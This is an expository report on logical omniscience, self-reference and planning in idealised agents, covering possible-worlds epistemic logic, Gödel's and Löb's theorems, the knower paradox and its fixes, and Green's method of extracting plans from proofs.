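# Logical Omniscience, Planning and Self-Reference in Idealised AI Agents

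## Background: perfect reasoners, plans and sentences about themselves

Logical omniscience is the property of knowing every logical consequence of what one knows, however long the proof. No person or machine has it. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists still assume it in many of their models of rational agents, because it lets them ignore the time and effort that reasoning takes and ask what an agent should conclude or do. The assumption comes from epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief. It causes problems when the agent can reason about its own program. In the study of formal proof, another branch of logic, Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in the 1950s found limits on what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. Those limits apply even to an agent that makes no mistakes and never runs out of time, so it is not obvious that a perfect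 reasoner can plan.

### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave epistemic logic its usual form. A possible world is a complete way things might be. An agent knows a sentence when the sentence is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who can hear her yard but not see it. The example uses two sentences, "there is a hen in the yard" and "there is a dog in the yard", which allow four possible worlds: both animals, only the hen, only the dog, or neither. In fact there is a hen and no dog. Zoe hears clucking all day but no barking, so she can rule out the two worlds without a hen but cannot tell the other two apart. She knows there is a hen because both remaining worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there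 is a dog, since only one of them does. She also knows that she does not know this, because she does not know it in either world.

Write Kφ for "the agent knows φ". Two principles hold in every model of this kind:

- **Closure under implication:** K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ). An agent that knows an implication and knows its first half also knows its second half.
- **Necessitation:** if φ is a theorem, then Kφ is a theorem too.

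Logical omniscience follows from necessitation and closure. Suppose Zoe knows φ, and ψ follows logically from φ. Then φ → ψ is a theorem, so by necessitation she knows φ → ψ. By closure she also knows ψ, however long the proof from φ to ψ is. In terms of worlds, a theorem is true in all of them, so Zoe cannot leave open a world in which it fails.

### The axioms of arithmetic and a theorem out of reach

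Peano arithmetic (PA) is a short, standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. Two axioms define addition and two define multiplication. The rest is the principle of induction, that whatever holds of zero, and passes from each number to the next, holds of every number. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls it an absurd consequence of the possible-worlds account that anyone who knows these axioms knows all the theorems of PA.

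Let N be a 600-digit number that someone made by multiplying two secret primes, r and s. The sentence "r × s = N" follows from the axioms for addition and multiplication, so a logically omniscient agent that knows the axioms also knows this sentence. Mathematicians don't know it, even with computers, which is why people can use numbers like N to keep messages secret. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) gives this sort of case, an eavesdropper who cannot factor large numbers, as one where assuming omniscience gives the wrong model. The proof is easy to check, since a laptop can multiply r and s instantly, but real reasoners lack a way to find it.

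Hintikka saw the gap and at first defended the logic anyway. On his 1962 reading, the logic describes which denials an agent can defend. Someone who knows the axioms and denies a distant theorem is not dishonest or irrational, but the denial is "indefensible" because an argument the person would accept could overturn it. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, shows that this defence fails as stated. Some sentences are too long for anyone to parse, so no argument for them would persuade anybody, yet they count as known in the logic. Conversely, everyone accepts that nothing is both red all over and green all over, yet this is not a truth of logic. Replacing "an argument the person would accept" with "a proof" makes the definition match the logic exactly, but the definition then no longer justifies the logic. The idea of commitment has outlasted this defence. *Stress-Testing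 the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) applies it to language models: a model that asserts p becomes committed to other sentences, which it cannot then deny without incoherence.

Robert Stalnaker derives closure from his account of belief, not from an assumption about how clever believers are. He holds that to believe P is to be in a state that one would be in, under good conditions, only if P were true. If P entails Q, one would also be in that state, under good conditions, only if Q were true, so anyone who believes P believes Q. Stalnaker must then explain why people seem not to know theorems. One of his answers is that a mind holds its beliefs in separate fragments and does not always combine them. Another is that someone who seems ignorant of a theorem does not know what a sentence expresses. Soysal, in *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach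 to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, criticises the first answer and defends the second, adding a computational model of belief so that it no longer implies that people know more mathematics than they do.

Other logicians changed the models. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of doing so, and the eavesdropper shows how each one works:

- The syntactic approach simply lists, for each world, the sentences the agent knows. "r × s = N" is not on the eavesdropper's list.
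- Awareness logic requires two things for knowledge: the sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of it. The eavesdropper knows the factorisation only implicitly, never having had r and s in mind.
- Algorithmic knowledge gives the agent a procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?". If the eavesdropper's procedure tries divisors up to a billion and gives up, it returns "?".
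- Impossible worlds, which Hintikka adopted in 1975, let the agent treat as possible some worlds that contain a hidden contradiction, such as one where r does not divide N.

All four approaches can represent any finite set of known sentences. Halpern and Pucella prove that no law of knowledge then holds, so an agent can know "φ and ψ" without knowing φ. The approaches are equivalent only if the agent is allowed to rule out every genuine world, which it cannot do when it assigns probabilities to worlds. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the problem as one of balance between idealisation and the logical abilities of the agents in the model, which seems right.

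Parikh doubts that any of these repairs addresses the real question, which is how to measure what someone knows. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which was unsettled when he wrote. Lack of awareness doesn't explain why nobody knew whether it was true. Nor, Parikh argues, can the amount of computation required explain ignorance of a single sentence, because if the sentence is true, some sound system has it as an axiom and proves it in one line. The point about awareness is hard to answer, but the one about computation seems too quick, because an agent reasons from the axioms it has, and a proof from those may be very long.

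Omniscience is a useful assumption for studying limits, though, because if an agent that knows every consequence of its knowledge still cannot plan, a faster computer will not help it. In *Idealization, epistemic logic, and epistemology*, Yap compares omniscient knowers to idealised scientific models, which describe something real but leave part of it out.

### All consequences, all truths, unlimited time

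A logically omniscient agent knows everything that follows from its premises, but it doesn't necessarily know everything that is true. Zoe could be logically omniscient and still not know about the dog if her premises implied nothing about it.

An agent that knows every consequence of PA still misses some truths of arithmetic, because of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* explains that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic leaves some sentences of its own language neither provable nor refutable. For each such sentence in PA, either the sentence or its negation is true, but PA proves neither. The agent can add a missing truth as a new axiom, but the larger system will also miss some truths. The theorem shows only that each such system misses some truths, not that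 some truths are unprovable in any absolute sense. It does not apply to arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, or to Euclidean geometry in its standard first-order form, both of which are complete.

Unlimited computing time differs from logical omniscience. A program can write out every finite string of symbols in order of length, check which strings are proofs from the axioms of PA, and print what they prove. It eventually prints every theorem. It never prints a sentence that has no proof, but at no point can it conclude that the sentence will never appear. In computability theory's terms, a machine can list the theorems of PA but cannot decide which sentences are theorems. An omniscient agent has all the theorems at once and the machine gets each of them eventually, but neither gets the truths that PA cannot prove. To determine that a proof does not exist, the machine would need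 a halting oracle, an imagined device that immediately reports whether a program ever stops.

### Agents, utilities and plans

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses among options, called its actions. In this report it is usually a computer program. Its goal can be a single condition, such as "the hen has eaten", but theorists mostly write goals as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A plan is a course of action laid out in advance. It can be a fixed sequence, a strategy that branches on what the agent finds out, or a program with loops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a strict definition of knowing how to reach a goal, which requires a single plan that, from every world the agent cannot rule out, runs to the end without getting stuck and leaves the goal true.

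Suppose Zoe wants to feed the hen but is afraid of the dog, which she thinks is as likely to be outside as not. She gets 5 units of utility for feeding the hen in peace, −20 for meeting the dog, and 0 for staying indoors. Going straight out has an expected utility of (5 − 20)/2 = −7.5, which is worse than the 0 she gets by staying in. Her best plan is to open the door a crack, look, and go out only if there is no dog, which has an expected utility of (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. This plan does not guarantee that the hen gets fed, so by the strict definition Zoe does not know how to feed it, but she can still rank her plans by expected utility.

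The statistician Leonard Savage argued that an observer can work out an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices, if those choices satisfy certain axioms. Parikh points out that few real agents are rational in Savage's sense, and gives the example of Carol, who assigns a probability of 0.3 to event X, 0.3 to event Y, and 0.8 to "X or Y", although the last cannot exceed 0.6. At her own odds, Carol will sell three tickets that pay $10 if X happens, if Y happens, and if neither does, for $3, $3 and $2. A buyer can get all three for $8, and at least one always pays. Carol can hold such beliefs, but if she bets on them this way she loses at least $2 whatever happens. Logical inductors, which assign probabilities to sentences nobody has yet proved, build on this link between logical errors and losing bets.

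A planning agent reasons with sentences of the form "if I do this, then that happens", but "if" means less in formal logic than it does in conversation. The material implication p → q is false only when p is true and q is false, so it is true whenever p is false. On any day that Zoe stays indoors, "if Zoe goes out, the hen lays a golden egg" is true as a material implication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure* notes that such a conditional is true if there happen to be no cases with a true first half and a false second half, even where such cases are possible. This is harmless in mathematics but dangerous for an agent comparing actions, most of which it will never take. It gives rise to the 5-and-10 problem, in which an agent takes $5 instead of $10.

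### How a program can contain a description of itself

A sentence that mentions itself by quoting itself in full would have to contain the quotation, which would contain another quotation, and so on for ever. The way out is to use a recipe in place of a copy:

> "written after its own quotation makes a sentence of twenty-two words" written after its own quotation makes a sentence of twenty-two words.

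The words in quotation marks are only half of the sentence. The other half describes what to do with them, and doing it gives back the whole. (It does have twenty-two words.) Programmers call a program built this way a quine, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. In the language Python, one line is enough:

```
s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template with a gap, which Python marks as `%r`. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is an exact copy of the program. A program that can rebuild its own source code can also count the letters in that code, simulate it, or look for proofs about what it will do.

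Gödel did the same with arithmetic. He gave every formula a code number, so that putting a number into a formula became a calculation on codes. PA can express facts about calculations, and therefore about its own formulas. By the diagonal lemma, for any property A that PA can express, there is a sentence D such that PA proves D ↔ A(code of D). In effect, D is the statement that D has property A.

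*Supplement to Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Raatikainen, 2015) gives the proof in symbols. It has the same structure as the quine. Let B(x) be the formula "the sentence obtained by putting the number x into the formula with code x has property A". Let k be the code of B(x), and let D be the sentence B(k). Then D amounts to the claim that the sentence obtained by putting k into the formula with code k has property A. The formula with code k is B(x), and putting k into it gives B(k), which is D, so D amounts to the claim that D has property A.

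The most important property for what follows is having a proof. □φ stands for the sentence of arithmetic "some number is the code of a proof of φ in PA". Applying the diagonal lemma to "has no proof" gives Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, that proof would have a code, and PA would prove that this number codes a proof of G, so it would prove □G. PA would also prove ¬□G, which follows from G, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent PA therefore does not prove G, and G is true because it is equivalent to the absence of such a proof. If PA is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true, it does not prove ¬G either, because ¬G is false.

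### Löb's theorem

Let ⊥ stand for a plain falsehood such as 2 = 1. "PA is consistent" is then the sentence ¬□⊥. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥. PA can prove, by the argument of the previous paragraph, that if PA is consistent, G holds. If PA also proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove G.

An inconsistent system proves everything, so a system that leaves any sentence unproved is consistent. PA can prove this implication. If PA proved ¬□φ for any φ, it would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent. So unlike Zoe, who knew that she did not know about the dog, an agent whose knowledge is exactly the set of theorems of PA never knows, of any sentence, that PA has no proof of it.

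Gödel's sentence amounts to "I have no proof". In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether the opposite sentence, which amounts to "I have a proof", is true. Löb answered with a more general result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, PA proves □C → C only in the trivial case where PA already proves C. PA does prove □C → C for Henkin's sentence, so PA proves the sentence, and it is true.

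This is odder than it may look. We believe that whatever PA proves is true, so □C → C seems safe for every C. PA can prove it only for sentences it has proved anyway. Löb's proof uses three facts about □:

- **(a)** If PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- **(b)** PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- **(c)** PA proves □A → □□A.

The facts labelled (a) and (b) are the two principles of omniscience again, with □ in place of K. Now suppose that PA proves □C → C. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L for which PA proves L ↔ (□L → C). In words, L amounts to "if L has a proof, then C". PA proves each of these lines:

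1. L → (□L → C). This is one half of the fact that defines L.
2. □(L → (□L → C)). Line 1 has a proof, so (a) applies.
3. □L → □(□L → C). This follows from line 2 by (b).
4. □L → (□□L → □C). Use (b) again, on the second half of line 3.
5. □L → □□L. This is (c).
6. □L → □C. Lines 4 and 5 give it: if L has a proof, so does C.
7. □L → C. Combine line 6 with the supposition □C → C.
8. L. Line 7 is exactly what L amounts to.
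9. □L. Line 8 has a proof, so (a) applies.
10. C. This follows from lines 7 and 9.

The second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem where C is ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is the same sentence as ¬□⊥, if PA proves its own consistency, it proves ⊥. Löb's theorem also shows how □ differs from knowledge. Epistemic logic has the law Kφ → φ, meaning that whatever one knows is true, but if PA proved □φ → φ for every φ, it would prove every sentence.

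*The Cartoon Guide to Löb's Theorem* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contains a puzzle that is a good test of whether a reader has understood the proof. Löb's theorem lets us prove C whenever we have □C → C, so it seems that (□C → C) → C is itself a theorem. By the rules of material implication, (X → Y) → Y implies "if not X, then Y". Any sentence without a proof would then be true, including 2 = 1, which has no proof.

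Löb's theorem requires PA to have proved □C → C, and the mistake is to assume it instead. Lines 1 to 8 still go through under that assumption, but line 8 then depends on it. Line 9 fails because □L means that PA has a proof of L from its own axioms, and we only have a proof from those axioms plus the assumption.

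## Choosing how the agent represents its own knowledge

A planning agent sometimes has to work out what it does not know. *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (Bolander, 2003) gives the example of a robot that knows the positions of a black, a white and a dotted block. A user asks it to put a striped block on the dotted one. The robot has no information about a striped block, so it should ask where the block is, but it can do that only if it can conclude that it doesn't know. Its language therefore needs sentences about its own knowledge, and the designer must choose how the knowledge symbol K works in them.

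In epistemic logic K is usually an operator. It attaches to a sentence and forms a longer sentence, as "not" does. The alternative is to make K a predicate, which applies to the name of a sentence. Gödel's code numbers can serve as names, and Kφ is then short for "K(code of φ)". The change looks small, but a variable can stand for a number and cannot stand for a sentence. Only with a predicate can Bill, one of Bolander's software agents, express "everything Sue knows, I know":

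> ∀x (K_Sue(x) → K_Bill(x))

Such sentences are useful. Suppose a third agent, Ole, sends Bill and Sue to look for information about cool jazz on the internet. Their reports show that Bill visited every site Sue did, so Ole infers that Bill knows everything Sue knows about it. Ole can then question only Bill and give Sue another task. If knowledge were represented by an operator, the designer would have to foresee this case and add a "knows at least as much as" operator with its own axioms. The designer would have to do the same for "is ignorant about" and every other such relation.

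A predicate also does not force logical omniscience on the agent, because the designer can count φ as known and leave out a sentence that φ implies. Most designers will still want the agent to know some of the consequences of what it knows. A robot may know that the dotted block is on the black one, and that two blocks cannot each be on top of the other, but without an axiom like closure it cannot come to know that the black block is not on the dotted one.

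### The knower paradox

Once K is a predicate, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D that amounts to "the agent does not know D". David Kaplan and Richard Montague showed in 1960 that D leads to a contradiction. Grim's *Truth, Omniscience, and the Knower* describes their paradox as a purified form of the surprise examination, a puzzle in which a teacher tells the class that an exam will fall on a day they will not know in advance.

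The derivation needs two assumptions, which both sound harmless: whatever the agent knows is true, and the agent knows whatever it proves.

1. D ↔ ¬K(D). The diagonal lemma gives this.
2. K(D) → D. Whatever the agent knows is true.
3. K(D) → ¬K(D). Combine lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬K(D). By line 3, K(D) would refute itself.
5. D. This follows from lines 1 and 4.
6. K(D). The agent has just proved D, so it knows D.

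Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so this agent can prove that any given plan reaches the goal and also that the same plan fails.

D has the same form as Gödel's sentence G, with K in place of □. The contradiction does not arise in PA because PA has no general counterpart of line 2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □G → G only if it proves G. A second agent can know D without contradiction, because D is about the first agent's knowledge.

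Bolander argues that the robot with the striped block can run into the problem D raises even if nobody sets out to write a self-referential sentence. Let N be the sentence "I know no sentence about the striped block", where a sentence is about the block if it contains the block's name. Suppose the robot knows N. Then N is true, so the robot knows no sentence containing the block's name. But N contains the block's name, so the robot does not know N, which contradicts the assumption.

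Bolander repairs N by restricting which sentences it covers. First, N should not cover sentences that contain K, which excludes N itself. Second, N should cover only simple facts, such as "the striped block is on the floor", and their negations. This second restriction is needed because the robot knows by logic alone that the striped block is on the floor or is not on the floor, and that sentence contains the block's name. The repaired N causes no contradiction.

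### Montague's and Thomason's theorems

Line 6 assumes that the agent knows everything it can prove, including what it proves from the assumption that its knowledge is true. Later results show how far this assumption can be weakened. They use axioms from the following list, in which Q is a weak part of PA that lacks induction.

| Axiom | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Kφ → φ | What the agent knows is true |
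| Known truth | K(Kφ → φ) | The agent knows each case of Truth |
| Arithmetic | Kφ, for each theorem φ of Q | The agent knows basic arithmetic and logic |
| Closure | K(φ → ψ) → (Kφ → Kψ) | The agent can combine what it knows |
| Consistency | ¬(Kφ ∧ K¬φ) | The agent never knows both a sentence and its negation |
| Positive introspection | Kφ → KKφ | The agent knows what it knows |
| Negative introspection | ¬Kφ → K¬Kφ | The agent knows what it does not know |

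Montague proved in 1963 that Truth, Known truth, Arithmetic and Closure, applied to every sentence, are inconsistent with Q. Truth gives ¬K(D), as in line 4. But the agent can make the same argument, since it knows line 1 by Arithmetic and line 2 by Known truth. By Closure it then knows D, so K(D) holds as well. *Possible Worlds Semantics and the Liar* presents this result and the 1960 one as generalisations of Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language like that of arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

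Richmond Thomason showed in 1980 that giving the agent beliefs in place of knowledge does not avoid the problem, even though beliefs can be false. With B for belief, we drop Truth but assume the agent believes that its beliefs are true. D now amounts to "the agent does not believe D".

1. B(D ↔ ¬B(D)), by Arithmetic.
2. B(B(D) → D), because the agent believes that its beliefs are true.
3. B(¬B(D)), from lines 1 and 2 by Closure.
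4. B(D), from lines 1 and 3 by Closure.
5. B(B(D)), from line 4 by Positive introspection.

Lines 3 and 5 violate Consistency. The agent believes D, believes that it believes D, and believes that it doesn't believe D. Closure idealises the agent, so a critic could blame the contradiction on that idealisation. *A theorem concerning syntactical treatments of nonidealized belief* asserts a similar impossibility without Closure or any other idealisation, although an erratum corrected several of its lemmas and one of its theorems.

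Bolander also proves that Arithmetic, Closure, Consistency and both kinds of introspection are jointly inconsistent, without assuming any link between belief and truth. If the agent believed D, it would believe ¬B(D) by Closure and B(D) by Positive introspection, violating Consistency. So it does not believe D. By Negative introspection it then believes ¬B(D), and by Closure it believes D, which is a contradiction. The argument is shorter for knowledge because ¬K(D) follows directly from Truth, so Truth, Negative introspection, Arithmetic and Closure are also jointly inconsistent.

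### Ways out and what they cost

The simplest way to avoid the paradox is to keep K as an operator. The diagonal lemma needs a formula with a gap for a number, such as "the agent does not know x", and an operator leaves no such gap. However, Bill then cannot express "everything Sue knows, I know". Grim, in *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, also argues that merely treating K as an operator is not enough to escape the paradox, and Perlis, in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, shows that modal logics are no safer than predicate ones if they have the same means of substituting sentences into sentences. The protection comes from how little the language can express, so a designer who later extends the language may lose this protection without noticing.

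A designer can also keep the predicate but apply the axioms only to some sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque proved in 1988 that the axioms in Montague's theorem are consistent if they cover only "regular" sentences, in which K always applies to the name of a particular regular sentence and never to a variable. The same holds for the axioms in Thomason's theorem. But Bolander points out that regular sentences express nothing that an operator could not, so this restriction removes the reason for choosing a predicate.

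Bolander's thesis recovers much of what they lose. The method is to draw a graph with an arrow from each sentence to the sentences that its truth depends on. If every path of arrows comes to an end, one can assign truth values from the ends backwards, and the axioms have a model. D fails the test, since its truth depends on K(D) and the truth of K(D) depends on D. With this method Bolander proves two consistency theorems, each covering a larger class of sentences than the regular ones:

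- A "grounded" sentence can have a variable under K only inside the name of another sentence. "Ole knows that Bill knows everything Sue knows" qualifies, but "Bill knows everything Sue knows" does not. Ole can therefore hold this piece of knowledge but cannot use Truth to conclude that it is so.
- A "protected" sentence may have a variable under K if a condition limits the variable to regular sentences. "Bill knows every regular sentence that Sue knows" qualifies, and so does the repaired N.

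Any selection of the seven axioms is consistent when it covers only protected sentences. The agent can then use the axioms to reason about "none of my regular beliefs contradict each other", but not about "none of my beliefs contradict each other". This restriction can't be loosened much, because the consistency theorem fails if the condition admits grounded sentences in place of regular ones. Bolander also cites a proof by Vann McGee that no program can list the axioms of a largest consistent selection. This still looks like the best option for a designer who needs quantified knowledge, since the agent keeps classical logic and all seven axioms.

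A hierarchy of languages, modelled on Tarski's treatment of truth, splits K into K₁, K₂, K₃ and so on. K₁ covers sentences without any K, K₂ also covers sentences with K₁, and each later predicate extends this by one level. The sentence that amounts to "I do not know₁ this" is then true, and the agent can know₂ it. But no predicate covers all levels, so the agent cannot express "nothing I know, at any level, is false". The levels are also awkward when agents reason about each other. If Bill thinks that one of Sue's beliefs is false, and Sue thinks the same about Bill, each needs a level above the highest one the other uses.

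Another option is to give up an axiom. For example, K can be read as "PA proves". If PA is sound, this reading satisfies Truth, Arithmetic, Closure, Consistency and Positive introspection. Known truth fails, by Löb's theorem, and so does Negative introspection, because PA never proves that a sentence has no proof. D becomes Gödel's sentence, which is true but never known to the agent. The agent also leaves the sentence "whatever I know is true" undecided, although it is true. Proof-based agents, which choose their actions by searching for proofs, accept these limits.

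A designer can also weaken the logic. Leora Morgenstern's 1986 theory of planning, knowledge and action drops the law of excluded middle, the principle that for any sentence, either it or its negation holds. D can then be neither true nor false, and the step from line 3 to line 4 is no longer valid. The agent also can't use that kind of inference in arguments unrelated to D.

### Belief logics and Löb's theorem

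In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) examines what happens to the standard operator logics if the agent can form self-referential sentences. Ahrenbach argues that people can form such sentences and advanced artificial agents will, so a logic that rules them out is unsuitable for these agents. The sentence L from the proof of Löb's theorem, together with Closure, Positive introspection and the rule that the agent knows whatever it proves, implies Löb's theorem for K: K(Kφ → φ) → Kφ.

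This makes any logic that has Truth inconsistent. Truth is an axiom, so the agent knows every case of it. By Löb's theorem the agent then knows every sentence, and by Truth every sentence is true. Hintikka's logic of knowledge, S4, has exactly these axioms. S5, the most common logic of knowledge, replaces Positive introspection with Negative introspection, but Positive introspection follows from its axioms, so S5 becomes inconsistent too.

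The usual logic of belief, KD45, has no Truth axiom, but its Consistency axiom implies B⊥ → ⊥, which means that the agent does not believe the falsehood ⊥. The agent believes this implication because it is a theorem, and Löb's theorem then gives B⊥, so the agent believes ⊥. A system by Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann that combines knowledge with belief fails for both.

This extends Bolander's theorem for belief, which needed Negative introspection. An agent that believes its own axioms must give up Closure, Consistency or Positive introspection, even if it lacks Negative introspection. The agent whose knowledge is what PA proves can keep all three because it does not know that it is consistent.

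Ahrenbach proposes two logics in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived. Both keep Truth for knowledge, Consistency for belief, and Closure for both. In both, the agent knows whatever it proves and believes whatever it knows. Neither has Positive or Negative introspection. Instead, the stronger logic has the Reasonable Belief axiom: if the agent believes φ, it does not believe that it doesn't know φ. The weaker logic requires only that the agent does not *know* that it doesn't know φ. Ahrenbach rejects the stronger axiom that an agent believes it knows whatever it believes, because that would bring back Positive introspection for belief.

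These logics avoid the problem posed by Löb's theorem, but the knower paradox still applies to them. The six-line derivation of a contradiction from D uses only Truth and the rule that the agent knows what it proves, and both logics have these. It does not use introspection or Closure. If the agent can form L, there is no evident reason why it cannot form D.

The stronger logic also leads to a contradiction about belief. Let E be a sentence equivalent to "I do not believe E". If the agent believed E, it would believe that it does not believe E, and therefore that it does not know E, which Reasonable Belief forbids. So the agent does not believe E. But this proves E, and the agent believes whatever it proves, so it does believe E. Dropping introspection therefore has to be combined with another solution, such as restricting the axioms to protected sentences.

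### A check for a proposed set of axioms

1. See whether K can apply to a variable. If K is an operator, and the language has no means of naming sentences and substituting into them, the agent cannot form D and the standard logics are safe. Repeat the check whenever the language grows.
2. If K is a predicate, see which sentences the axioms cover. If they cover only protected sentences, any selection from the table is consistent.
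3. If they cover every sentence and include Arithmetic and Closure, reject the set if it also contains any of these combinations:
   - Truth and Known truth
   - Truth and Negative introspection
   - Known truth, Consistency and Positive introspection
   - Consistency, Positive introspection and Negative introspection
4. See whether the agent knows everything it can prove, its own axioms included. If it does, and the axioms cover D, reject Truth even on its own. With Closure, also reject Consistency together with Positive introspection.
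5. If the set passes, look for a model, because the combinations above may not be the only bad ones. The easiest model to try is to read K as "PA proves" and see whether every axiom comes out true.

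## Deriving a plan from what the agent knows

An agent with a consistent representation of its knowledge still has to act on it. One of the earliest proposals in artificial intelligence was that a program could deduce what to do from the facts it was given. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) described a then-unbuilt program called the "advice taker". Its user would tell it facts and wishes in a formal language, and it would act whenever it deduced a sentence of the form do(...).

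In the paper's example, someone sitting at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(car, home), rules about where one can walk and drive, and want(at(I, airport)). The program deduces that walking leads from the desk to the car and driving from the car to the airport. From this it deduces do(go(desk, car, walking)) and carries it out.

McCarthy proposed that a program has common sense if it automatically deduces "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what it knows. A logically omniscient agent deduces every logical consequence of what it knows, so it is the most favourable case for his proposal.

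### The case that logic is enough

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) divide intelligence into two parts. The epistemological part is a representation of the world from which the solutions to problems follow. The heuristic part is the mechanism that finds those solutions. They define information as adequate for a problem if it logically implies that a certain strategy will solve the problem.

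An omniscient agent doesn't need the heuristic part, because if its information is adequate, it already knows that the strategy works. Commenting on the advice taker in 1958, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel considered the decisive question to be how a machine with millions of facts in memory could pick out the few that matter. An omniscient agent doesn't have to pick them out, because it draws every conclusion that follows from all its facts.

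Logic can also handle complicated plans. McCarthy and Hayes consider a plan for John to get home by walking 17 blocks south, turning right and walking until a sign reads "Chestnut Street". This plan is a program with two loops. From some facts of geography and the principle of induction, one can prove that the program stops and that John is then at home. If every plan is a program, and every claim that a program works is a sentence of logic, then a planner seems to need only the consequences of what it knows.

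### Reading a plan off a proof

The underlying formalism is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. A fluent is anything that can vary between situations, such as whether it is raining. The term result(p, σ, s) stands for the situation that results when person p carries out strategy σ, starting in situation s. Nobody can describe a situation completely, but an agent can know facts about it and deduce others.

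Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, turned this into a working method. The user asks the program to prove that some situation satisfies the goal, and the program records which situation the proof constructs. The smallest interesting example has a robot, a box and two possible pushes. Write At(x, s) for "the box is at x in situation s", and push(x, y, s) for the situation after the robot, starting in s, pushes the box from x to y. There are three axioms:

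- **A1.** At(b, s₁)
- **A2.** ∀s (At(b, s) → At(c, push(b, c, s)))
- **A3.** ∀s (At(c, s) → At(d, push(c, d, s)))

The box starts at b. Pushing it from b takes it to c, and pushing it from c takes it to d. The goal is to have it at d, so the theorem to prove is ∃s At(d, s).

Green's program, QA3, uses proof by contradiction. It assumes that there is no situation in which the box is at d and attaches a placeholder, Answer(s), to that assumption. Each step of the proof fills in more of the placeholder.

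1. ¬At(d, s) ∨ Answer(s). Either the box is not at d in s, or s is an answer.
2. ¬At(c, s) ∨ Answer(push(c, d, s)). This follows from line 1 and A3.
3. ¬At(b, s) ∨ Answer(push(c, d, push(b, c, s))). This follows from line 2 and A2.
4. Answer(push(c, d, push(b, c, s₁))). This follows from line 3 and A1.

Only the answer remains of the assumption. Read from the inside out, it gives the plan, which is to start in s₁ and push the box from b to c, then from c to d. The proof found the last action first because it worked backwards from the goal.

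QA3 also solved the three-disc Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs, in seven moves. It generated 98 intermediate statements and kept 25, of which the proof needed 13. But several people who wrote axioms for the puzzle got no solution because the program ran out of time or memory. The choice between logically equivalent sets of axioms makes no difference to an omniscient agent. It has every plan that provably works, including those that no real theorem prover could find.

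But a proof that the goal is reachable doesn't always contain a plan. In Green's example, an automaton starts at point a and has to reach d. Action i takes it to either b or c, and the axioms don't specify which. From b, action j leads to d, and from c, action k does. The axioms therefore prove that the automaton is at d in some situation, but the answer QA3 extracts is "i then j, or i then k", which nobody can carry out as it stands. Adding axioms for a test and a branch changes the answer to "do i; if you are at b, do j; otherwise do k". So the designer has to supply a language for plans as well as facts, and a logically omniscient agent can find only the plans that language can express.

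### Goals do not follow from facts

In the airport example, the goal is one of the premises. McCarthy points out that the machine cannot be expected to have want(at(I, airport)) in memory already. McCarthy and Hayes likewise describe the goals of their reasoning program as "given by the experimenter".

Without want(at(I, airport)), the airport premises do not entail any sentence of the form want(w) or do(y), because the remaining premises have a model in which the agent wants nothing and does nothing. In those premises, "want" and "do" occur only in rules such as "if the agent wants w, and a program that starts with y can bring w about, then do(y)". If we interpret both words as true of nothing, every such rule is true because its condition is false, and the other premises are unaffected. An omniscient agent with only these premises would know how to reach the airport and how to avoid it,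 but would stay at the desk because it could not derive any action.

The three axioms about the box imply that two particular pushes will move it to d. An agent can use this theorem to get the box to d or, if it wants to keep the box away from d, to learn which pushes to avoid.

Even with a goal, the agent can deduce too much. Bar-Hillel asked why the traveller should not take a taxi or cancel the flight. McCarthy replied that the example was not meant to reflect the real world. But the question is harder for an omniscient agent than for an ordinary program, which can act on the first conclusion it reaches. If the premises also cover taxis, an omniscient agent using the rule above concludes both do(walk to the car) and do(call a taxi) at once, along with the first step of every detour that still ends at the airport. To choose among these plans, the agent needs a ranking, such as a utility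 function, which the designer must also provide.

### Facts that the agent lacks

Suppose an agent wants to open a safe. One of the axioms in McCarthy and Hayes amounts to the claim that if a person is at a combination safe and dials its combination, the safe will be open. Green's method, applied to this axiom, produces the plan "dial the combination of the safe". The plan is correct, and the agent is physically able to carry it out, but it may not know the combination.

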